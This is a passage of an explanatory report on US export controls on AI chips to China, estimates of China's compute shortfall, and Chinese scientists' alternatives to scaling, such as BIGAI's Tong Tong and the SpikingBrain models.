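# Chip scarcity under US export controls and the Chinese debate over scaling to AGI

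## What do the US export controls restrict, and how large is China's compute gap?

Since October 2022, US export controls have required a government licence to supply China with the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI) or the machines that make them. Since November 2026, a licence has also been required to supply large-scale remote computing on such processors. How much the controls hurt Chinese AI research depends on how much AI needs chips. Over the past decade, developers have improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Many expect this approach, the scaling route, to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks. It requires ever more computing power. Chinese developers have had to follow it with a fraction of the chips that American companies own, and some Chinese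 scientists think it is the wrong route to AGI.

The argument over US export controls changed in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American systems of the time. Some observers concluded that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Others wondered what DeepSeek could have done with more chips. Judging between these views requires a little technical background, knowledge of the rules, and some idea of how many chips China has.

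### Why larger models need more chips

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, and training sets their values. During training, the model predicts each next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge body of text, and the developer adjusts the parameters slightly after every batch to reduce the errors. Inference is running the finished model for users. Training is a large one-time expense for each model, while inference costs grow with every question users ask.

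A model's prediction error falls in a regular way as parameters, data and compute grow. This regularity is the scaling law. The version that researchers at Google's DeepMind fitted in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained, has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E a floor that no amount of scaling removes. A, B and the exponents come from experiments. Both exponents are near 0.3, so a developer who multiplies parameters and tokens by ten each will cut the removable part of the error roughly in half.

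The effect of that halving follows from a rule of thumb, C = 6ND. The number of operations in a training run (C) is about six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how each one should change. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which are divided into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token.

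Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations. The H100, a chip that the US company Nvidia launched in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40% of that. A thousand H100s would finish the training in under two days. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the same thousand chips would take almost six months, and finishing in two days would require 100,000 chips.

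According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, the compute used in a frontier training run has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a laboratory that kept its training compute constant would fall behind by a factor of almost 18 in two years.

A chip's performance in AI work depends on its memory speed and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. A large model does not fit on one processor, so thousands share the work and constantly exchange results. Slow links or slow memory leave processors waiting for data. US officials have had to choose which of these properties to restrict, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips around the restrictions.

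### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued the first package on 7 October 2022. Under the rules set out in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), sellers needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, computers containing them, or anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered certain chips made outside the United States. BIS justified the controls on military grounds, citing weapons development, military planning and autonomous systems, and also cited surveillance and human rights abuses.

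The package also restricted China's ability to make such chips itself. BIS required licences for chipmaking equipment and for goods going to any factory in China that produced processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or beyond, or memory above stated levels. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse them by default. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such factories.

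The rules did not cover chips already in China, and DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had plenty. High-Flyer went from 100 graphics processors (the kind of chip on which most AI runs) in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It then spent heavily on two data centres, at a time when only four other Chinese companies owned that many chips.

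The bigger loophole was in the definition of a restricted chip. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit on the bandwidth of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and left the processors unchanged, producing the A800 and the H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 that does the arithmetic of AI training just as fast but communicates with other chips more slowly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats the two limits as a specification error and credits the modified chips with enabling DeepSeek's rise. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS study by Barath Harithas, counts 790,000 A800s and H800s in China, with confirmed sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

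BIS closed that opening in October 2023, when *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) dropped link speed as a criterion. A chip now needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, meaning performance relative to chip area. Without the density limit, a seller could have replaced one large forbidden chip with several small legal ones. For some chips just below the limits, exporters had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm could no longer buy the chips without a licence by placing them in a subsidiary's data centre in Singapore.

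Nvidia's next design for the Chinese market, the H20, met the new limits with about 15% of an H100's processing performance, but its memory is faster than the H100's. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training and quite a good one for inference, where the processor is idle much of the time while data loads from memory. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip) and on more chipmaking equipment.

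In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and that never took practical effect.

A larger relaxation took effect on 15 January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge applications to sell the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay supply to US customers and that shipments to China will not exceed half the amount of the same product that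 US customers have bought. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits and were still blocked.

Although Washington permitted H200 sales to China, Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases and use domestic chips instead, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Both American and Chinese policy now limit the supply.

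Renting access to chips abroad stayed legal through all these changes. According to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this goes back to an official opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully ship to Shanghai without a licence. Megaspeed, a Singapore supplier of such services, was also suspected of sending the chips themselves on to China, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

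The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the renting of compute to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said it was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The fullest account is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule still regulates chips, not computing services as such. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The rule also covers a data centre that already holds the chips if it changes their use to serve such customers. Centres that were serving them before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

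"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. By the arithmetic above, 760 chips could train the 10-billion-parameter model in a little over two days but would need more than seven months for the larger one. The limit applies to a single site or a group of linked sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by networking several small data centres. It is less clear whether a Chinese customer could combine allowances from many unconnected operators, but separate clusters would be awkward to use for a single large training run anyway.

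The same rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes two exemptions. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports. The data-centre control also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which matters for firms like ByteDance, whose feeds run on such systems. BIS can grant licences, but nobody yet knows how freely it will. Chinese developers already expect delays, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

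### What China can make itself

The telecommunications company Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures processors for Huawei. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It has made 7-nanometre chips with older equipment by splitting each pattern into several simpler exposures, as CSIS describes. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error.

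Estimates of Ascend chip output differ widely. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, from the research institute Epoch AI, cites a reported target of 400,000 Ascend 910 chips for 2025 and adds that the supply was prone to defects and scattered among many developers. CSIS, using data from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, projected 1.9 million Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 together. Both can be right only if output in 2024 was several times the 2025 target, or if the sources counted different things.

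Part of the explanation may be that some "domestic" chips were made abroad. Despite the controls, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced a large number of chips that ended up in Chinese hands. RAND estimates that together they have the same computing power as about 1 million H100s, or 1 million H100-equivalents. That is far more than smuggling brought in, which was tens of thousands of chips even by high estimates. China cannot easily replenish this stock because the US tightened the rules for chip manufacturers in January 2025.

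Memory is another weak point. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* reports that most of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's AI chips comes from abroad, through purchase or smuggling. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, also lacks EUV machines. Huawei could therefore have enough processors but too little memory to finish the chips.

The best figures for 2026 come from Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View, who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies that spring. Huxiu published their report in Chinese translation as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* ("Chinese AI may be replaying Toyota's upset of Detroit", 2026). Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips that year. Azhar and Petrovic rate the chip as roughly equal to Nvidia's H100, which was by then about four years old, and put the planned volume at about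 a tenth of Nvidia's shipments the year before. Because Huawei's chips are both weaker and fewer, it trails Nvidia by more in total computing power than in the number of chips.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, sounds more optimistic about the hardware. He reportedly told investors in 2026 that Huawei's 950 SuperPod, which joins many Ascend chips into one large machine, is comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and that production capacity is the main constraint. Zhang's article for the business newspaper Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, takes the remark from meeting minutes that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed. The remark is consistent with the rating of the single chip, because a builder can make up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. However, this uses up chips faster, and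 Huawei is short of chips.

### How large is the gap?

Published figures for the gap range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 100, mostly because they measure different things.

The factor of 3 is a ratio of chip numbers. CSIS forecast that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. Each H20 counts the same as Nvidia's newest product. If all of the 1.9 million Nvidia chips that CSIS expected China to receive in 2024 and 2025 were H20s, they would equal fewer than 300,000 H100s in processing performance. The forecast leaves out smuggled chips and rented foreign ones, and including them would narrow the gap. It also includes H20 deliveries for a year in which sales stopped for several months, and correcting for that would widen the gap. CSIS expects the gap in computing power to be larger than the gap in chip numbers.

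Azhar and Petrovic instead measure computing power, and estimate that the American lead in deployable AI compute grew from three to one in 2023 to almost eight to one at the beginning of 2026. They estimate that Chinese laboratories had access to about as much compute at the end of 2025 as the United States had two years earlier. The two ratios are consistent if the average American chip is about two and a half times as powerful as the average Chinese one, which is plausible given how many H20s and older Ascends China owns. One-eighth is the more useful of the national figures, but it is an outside estimate of stocks that companies in both countries keep secret.

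Researchers inside Chinese companies give larger numbers because they compare laboratories, not countries. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek. Lin did not show how he reached that range, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. Still, the structure of the two industries would make the gap between laboratories wider than the gap between countries. Azhar and Petrovic point out in Huxiu that five American companies dominate their country's training compute, while in China many more developers, including the food-delivery company Meituan, share a smaller pool.

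Liang's figure falls inside Lin's range. According to the minutes Zhang saw, DeepSeek believes it has achieved results comparable to the leading American companies' with about one-twentieth of their computing power. It owns the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which arrived in the two months before the July 2026 report. That is about 20,000 H100-equivalents if "H-series" means chips with the full processing performance of an H100, and fewer if some are H20s.

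The one-twentieth estimate implies that a leading American laboratory has 400,000 H100-equivalents. This is roughly consistent with CSIS's forecast that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI would together hold 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024, or about 440,000 each. DeepSeek in the summer of 2026 therefore had about one-twentieth of what an American competitor had eighteen months earlier. American companies have kept expanding since then. By May 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts for more than 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, by Azhar and Petrovic's count, though much of it was still to be built. One-twentieth therefore probably overstates DeepSeek's present stock relative to its American competitors.

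Liang also said that the largest models have roughly 800 billion active parameters, against tens of billions for the most advanced Chinese ones. According to Liang, DeepSeek could not afford to train at that scale even if it spent its whole new funding round, more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), on compute. This is a little puzzling. By the 6ND rule, a run with 800 billion active parameters and, say, 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^25 operations, which 20,000 H100s at 40% of their peak would finish in three and a half months. Liang may have had a much longer run in mind. More likely, the cost of working "at that scale" includes everything around the final run: failed attempts, experiments that decide the design, later training stages, and the chips to serve so large a model. Azhar and Petrovic heard at every laboratory they visited that too little compute meant fewer experiments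 and smaller models.

CSIS raises a different objection to national totals. Harithas argues that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the largest American training runs. Harithas thinks it probably can, since 100,000 processors is a small part of 4.6 million. The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason not to treat one-eighth as a ceiling on what one Chinese project could do. But DeepSeek's 20,000 chips suggest that nobody had gathered chips on that scale for it by mid-2026. Harithas also expects concentrating chips to help less as frontier runs grow towards millions of chips, because even a concentrated Chinese stock would then not be enough.

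Lower investment in China also contributes to the compute gap. Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion, according to figures in Huxiu. Liang named both lower investment and the purchase restrictions as causes. Chinese laboratories would still own fewer chips than American ones without the controls, but none of these estimates separates the effect of the controls on the shortfall from that of lower investment.

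### Why serving users takes so many of the chips

The stock available for research is smaller still, because laboratories also need the same chips to serve users. Lin said that meeting daily demand already takes "the vast majority of our compute", while OpenAI and others put massive resources into next-generation research. Azhar and Petrovic assume that serving users takes about half of compute in China as a whole. On that assumption, Chinese laboratories had about as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American ones had in mid-2023.

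Answering users' questions, known as inference, can compete with training for computing power. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, while inference takes about 2N because it doesn't adjust the parameters. For a model of any size trained on 15 trillion tokens, inference will therefore have used about as many operations as training once users have run 45 trillion tokens through it. China's National Data Administration reported that the country's use had passed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. If all those tokens went through such models, inference would use as many operations each day as about three full training runs. The true figure is lower because much of the traffic goes to small models and because systems can store and reuse their work on text they have already read. Inference also uses chips less efficiently than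 training does, which partly offsets these reductions.

It is uncertain how Chinese demand compares with Western demand. Azhar and Petrovic estimate about 9,000 trillion tokens a month for China in February 2026, compared with about 4,000 trillion for the main American and European suppliers. The official Chinese figure is equivalent to a little over 4,000 trillion a month, which would make the two sides about equal. Even then, China would be serving about as many tokens with one-eighth of the compute. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, alone has 100 million daily users.

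Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, have worsened the compute shortage. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a podcast conversation with the researchers Chris Miller and Lennart Heim, gives the example of a model that used to reply in one second but might now take ten, during which its processors can't serve anyone else. DeepSeek, which did more than any other Chinese company to popularise such models, has run into this problem. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek began to cut off long conversations by non-paying users, who also noticed daily caps and a new limit on prompt length.

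## Which Chinese scientists doubt the scaling route, and what do they propose instead?

Several of China's leading AI scientists think larger models will not lead to AGI by themselves, however many chips the country obtains. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects their arguments from public statements, government plans and research papers. It came out in January 2025, and the opinions in it were formed before DeepSeek's R1.

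### Who the critics are

The critics hold senior posts in Chinese AI, and some build large models themselves. They disagree about how much is wrong with the scaling route.

The most outspoken critic of scaling is Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who founded and directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Zhu thinks nobody will reach AGI by adding parameters to existing models, and compares China's work on them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Shen Xiangyang, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, agrees that the current route will not produce real intelligence, however far ChatGPT develops. Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), believes that worthwhile AI has to mirror the structure of the human brain and the mechanisms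 of evolution.

Others would keep large models but add to them. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the model developer Zhipu, thinks the scaling law "still has a long way to go" but does not guarantee AGI. Tang argues that human-level AI must be embodied, meaning that it acts in an environment and learns from the results. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also expects scaling to keep working, and wants models to process input from several senses in real time. Xu Bo and Pu Muming of CAS think embodiment would help language models progress towards AGI. They also want to use learning rules closer to the brain's to improve or replace backpropagation, the compute-intensive procedure that calculates how each parameter should change during training. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, would combine language models with known physical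 principles and structured stores of facts.

Tang is a sceptic only in a limited sense, since a scientist can consider scale insufficient and still want every available chip. In July 2026, Tang told Zhipu's staff about a new "Touch High" plan, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

To see whether research matched the statements, Hannas and colleagues searched for papers since 2021, by mainly Chinese authors, about both AGI and large language models. A database search found 35 papers, and a web search 43 more. The lead analyst discarded 15 as off topic. A subject expert read the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on flaws that keep language models from becoming general.

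The 24 papers show that such research exists, but not how common it is, because the search terms selected papers about AGI and the study gives no total for Chinese work on language models. The papers are also not independent of the critics' statements, since at least 11 list a critic quoted in the study as an author, and Zhu Songchun is listed on six. Several of the rest propose improvements to language models, such as more efficient ways to adapt them to new tasks, rather than a substitute.

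There is little evidence of what the wider profession thinks. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, describes scepticism about language models as the prevailing consensus and cites a survey by CAS researchers in which most experts had negative attitudes to their development. The survey dates from March 2023, before the first Chinese chatbot was released, and Fu concedes that some experts may have changed their minds. A negative attitude could also reflect worry about what the models might do, rather than doubt about how far they can advance.

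### What do they object to?

Most of the objections in the CSET study would remain even if Chinese laboratories could buy all the chips they wanted. Zhang complains that a language model, which learns about the world mainly from how words occur together, cannot "truly understand the physical world". Zhu adds that it lacks causal reasoning, so it may learn that two things go together without being able to work out what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, points to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones, and to models' inability to tell when or why they are wrong.

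Zhu's objection about values is less familiar. For Zhu, AGI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself without instructions, and choose what to do based on its own values. Language models fail the last two requirements almost by design, because they wait for a user's request. The dispute is partly about definitions, since a system that does only what people ask could still meet the usual definition of AGI, and many users would prefer such a system.

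Objections about waste are harder to classify. Zheng says that large models consume too much data and computing power, and Zhang calls them computationally inefficient. Inefficiency would be a design fault even in a country with unlimited chips, so these count as objections of principle. But it matters more to a laboratory that cannot buy more chips.

None of the critics Hannas and colleagues quote mentions the export controls. The practical case against scaling appears mostly in Zhu's interviews. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reports Zhu's complaint that an American narrative presents data, compute and chips as barriers that other countries cannot overcome. He says this discourages investment elsewhere and draws capital to the United States. Zhu wants China to stop depending on foreign technology and foreign ideas.

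Zhu repeated the argument in a July 2026 interview with Tencent Technology. Zhu said that chips matter and that China must develop hardware and software it controls, but that a shortage of chips cannot explain every problem, since poorly used computing centres also waste money. Zhu thinks that the chips would not be enough even if China could get them, and that believing otherwise leaves China following an American plan.

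In a speech from the same month, *朱松纯两万字演讲* ("Zhu Songchun's 20,000-character speech"), Zhu (2026) goes further and lists the scaling law among the misjudgements that companies have used to attract investment. This conflates the scaling law, which is a measurement of how prediction error falls, with the forecast that AGI will emerge if developers follow the curve far enough. Zhu's criticism applies to the forecast, which the law does not imply.

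In the same speech, Zhu described language models as statistical pattern matchers that don't really understand, reason or grasp causes. The claim about reasoning is no longer tenable. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

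The other objections mostly still hold. A proof is entirely symbolic, so finding one is little evidence of an ability to learn from physical experience. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until near the end, so the proof is not evidence that the model sets its own goals. Current models still largely lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, and they still need enormous amounts of data. Zhu's narrower claim, that adding parameters is not enough, also remains open. Reasoning models get much of their ability from a later stage of training that rewards them for solving problems, so their achievements do not show what size alone can do.

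### Did the shortage produce the doubts?

The main ideas are older than the October 2022 controls. China's 2017 national AI plan already named general AI as a goal and recommended brain-inspired AI as a path to it, according to an earlier study by CSET. For that study, CSET collected 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 in which scientists at Chinese institutions worked on possible precursors of AGI, such as common-sense reasoning, brain-like chips and learning from few examples. CSET also had an older sample of 352 Chinese papers on similar themes, with an average publication year of 2016. CSET chose both sets of papers by topic, so they cannot show whether interest was growing, but they show that the research was well under way before the controls.

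VnExpress' *'I have to do it'* dates Zhu's own turn away from big data to around 2012, when a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton's group won the ImageNet image-recognition competition and set off the deep learning boom. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," Zhu wrote to the mathematician David Mumford, a former mentor. In April 2020, *Dark, Beyond Deep*, by Yixin Zhu, Gao and colleagues, with Zhu Songchun as last author, set out the programme that BIGAI now pursues. The team worked at UCLA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where no export control limited the supply of chips.

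The shortage therefore did not create the doubts, but it may have won them more support. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for "exploring new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired and embodied systems, although four of the five items in that part of its plan concerned large models. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of CAS, said that China must pursue general AI in multiple ways, and a month later Beijing's Haidian district issued a three-year plan for embodied AI. All of this came after both the first controls and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about a month after the controls. ChatGPT gave every government a reason to plan for general AI, so the two influences cannot be separated by their dates.

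Political control is another possible motive. Hannas and colleagues argue that large statistical models are awkward for the Chinese state because officials cannot see how they work or reliably censor what they produce. Zhu proposes a system with values built in from the start, which could appeal to officials whether or not China had enough chips.

### Small data, big tasks

Zhu's slogan "big data for small tasks" has changed its meaning since 2020. In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, it described training an image classifier on masses of labelled pictures to do one narrow job. Zhu and colleagues wanted the reverse, a single system that could solve many kinds of problem after little training. Language models have since weakened this criticism, because one model can translate, write programs and answer examination questions. In the version the CSET study describes, the big data are trillions of tokens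 of text and the small task is predicting the next word. That task is simple to state, but doing it well takes many different abilities, so calling it small is less convincing than it was for image classification.

The 2020 paper proposes common sense as a substitute for data and divides it into five areas: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility. In one example, a person looking at a picture of a kitchen knows that water is about to come out of the kettle, although none is visible. The person also understands that somebody has stood the ketchup bottle on its head so that gravity will help, and that there must be a glass table under the dog, which would otherwise be floating. A system that reasons about such hidden facts could need fewer training examples, since the same few principles explain many scenes. The paper supports this with a review of studies on separate problems,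 such as tool use and planning.

BIGAI's present framework, as Zhu explained it to Tencent Technology, has three parts: a cognitive architecture (C) that organises information and decisions; a set of abilities (U) covering perception, language, movement and learning; and values (V) that select the goals. The institute demonstrates the idea with an artificial child named Tong Tong. According to the South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*, the first version would fetch a stool to straighten a picture that hung too high, and would find a towel to wipe up spilled milk. The point of the demonstration was that Tong Tong noticed the spill and acted without an instruction, rather than just describing how to clean it up, as a chatbot could.

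BIGAI measures progress in years of child development with its own test, the *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, which covers vision, language, cognition, motion, learning and value. According to the South China Morning Post, the first Tong Tong, shown in early 2024, behaved like a child of three or four, but Global Times (2025) later put the same version at two to three. Version 2.0 followed in March 2025 and was rated at five to six. Yin, Lu and Li (2025) reported in *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End* that the developers expected it to reach the level of a full six-year-old by the end of that year.

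Version 3.0 appeared at a Beijing technology forum in March 2026. In July, Tencent Technology still reported the team's rating as age five to six, and only for some of the system's abilities. Either the forecast was too optimistic or nobody had updated the figure. The ages are also hard to interpret because the institute that built the system designed the test. To make a convincing case for small data, the institute would need to report how much data and compute went into Tong Tong and compare it with an ordinary model on the same household tasks.

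Zhu's route is also commercially unproven, and Tencent Technology asks whether it is foresight or an academic bet. Leading Chinese AI companies generally accept that large models may not be the last step to AGI, but consider them the most efficient tool available. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng regards world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave, as outside the main path to AGI.

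### Language models with spiking neurons

The second programme is much closer to ordinary language models. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the CAS Institute of Automation that imitate one feature of nerve cells. Xu Bo, one of the critics in the CSET study, directs the institute and is a senior author of the paper.

Nerve cells communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, and are silent most of the time. An artificial neuron normally passes on a decimal number, and the chip multiplies that number by a parameter for each connection. SpikingBrain first turns the number, x, into a whole number of spikes, s:

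s = round(x / V), where V = mean(|x|) / k

The threshold V depends on the average size of the numbers in that part of the network, and k is a constant that the developers choose. If V is 0.5, an output of 1.6 becomes three spikes and an output of 0.1 becomes none. A suitable chip adds the parameter three times for three spikes, and when there are none it skips the addition and doesn't fetch the parameter from memory. Negative numbers produce negative spikes, and the chip subtracts the parameter for each one. A single multiplication by V at the end restores the scale. Large counts would take many additions, so the developers can also send them as binary digits, which need far fewer spikes.

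The energy saving comes from replacing multiplications with additions and skipping silent neurons. In the smaller model, a channel (one of the numbers passed between layers) fires 1.13 spikes on average, and 18.4% of channels fire none. Pan and colleagues estimate the energy per operation at 0.034 picojoules, against 1.5 for a conventional 16-bit multiplication and addition, a reduction of 97.7%. Part of that reduction comes from using 8-bit numbers, which ordinary models can also use, and compared with 8-bit multiplication the reduction is 85.2%.

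Both percentages are for an idealised chip that works only when a spike arrives. Graphics processors run to a fixed clock and cannot take full advantage of silent neurons, so the energy saving was estimated rather than measured.

The speed gains that Pan and colleagues report come from a different change, to how the model processes earlier text. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the computation. The smaller SpikingBrain model alternates between layers that use only about the last 4,000 tokens and layers that compress everything earlier into a summary of fixed size, so its computation grows in proportion to the length. Given a prompt of a million tokens, it began its answer 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5, the standard Alibaba model that its developers adapted to make it. They extrapolate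 that it would begin more than 100 times sooner with four million tokens. But a fixed-size summary loses detail, and models that rely on one are known to be weaker at recalling particular facts from a long text.

The smaller model has 7 billion parameters. The larger is a mixture of experts with 76 billion, of which 12 billion are active. Both began as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. The developers converted them with about 150 billion more tokens, which they describe as about 2% of the data that training from scratch usually takes. By the 6ND rule, converting the smaller model took about 6 × 10^21 operations, while Alibaba's original training took about 8 × 10^23. Adopting the new design therefore takes relatively little compute if another developer has already done the large-scale training.

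The conversion also makes the models somewhat less capable. The scores below are percentages on multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart, and HellaSwag tests everyday common sense. Qwen2.5 appears twice because the developers used different test software for the two SpikingBrain models.

| Model | MMLU | CMMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
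| SpikingBrain-7B | 65.8 | 71.6 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 65.7 | 52.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same software as SpikingBrain-7B | 74.2 | 81.7 | 72.8 |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 73.6 | 78.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same software as SpikingBrain-76B | 75.3 | 81.5 | 73.4 |

The smaller model matches Meta's model on MMLU but scores more than eight points below the model it started from. The larger one comes within two points of Qwen2.5 on that test but has ten times as many total parameters. These scores are from before the developers switched on the spiking, which lowers the average on a similar set of tests by another one or two points.

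Pan and colleagues' use of Chinese chips matters more for the chip shortage than the spikes do, because it directly addresses dependence on Nvidia. They trained both models on hundreds of C550 processors from MetaX, a Chinese company whose staff contributed to the work. One run lasted more than two weeks without interruption. The smaller model used 23.4% of the chips' theoretical speed, against 25.8% on a cluster of Nvidia A800s with the same setup. These figures show that the software used a similar share of each chip's capacity, not that the C550 is as fast as the A800. Although the developers had to use outdated software versions on the MetaX machines, they showed that a Chinese cluster could train a model of this size.

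Their next model was smaller and used Nvidia chips again. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 into a 5-billion-parameter model that kept more than 95% of its average score on general tests. The language and image versions together took fewer than 7,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100s, or about nine days on 32 chips. The developers also simulated a dedicated spiking circuit, which drew 46.5% to 48.1% less power than an ordinary 8-bit one. The 2025 estimate of 85.2% covered less of the circuit, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the lower one is probably the better guide. Few developers could use such a circuit yet, since chips of this kind are "not yet widely available". The researchers have reduced the computing resources needed to process long texts, but they have not yet tested spiking in a model anywhere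 near the size of the leading ones, or trained a large one from scratch.

### Embodied agents in Wuhan

Two groups in Wuhan want AI to learn from an environment instead of a fixed body of text. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to proposals by Beijing scientists in 2021. In May 2021, the CAS Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry and research. In November 2022, Peking University set up an institute in the same zone, with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

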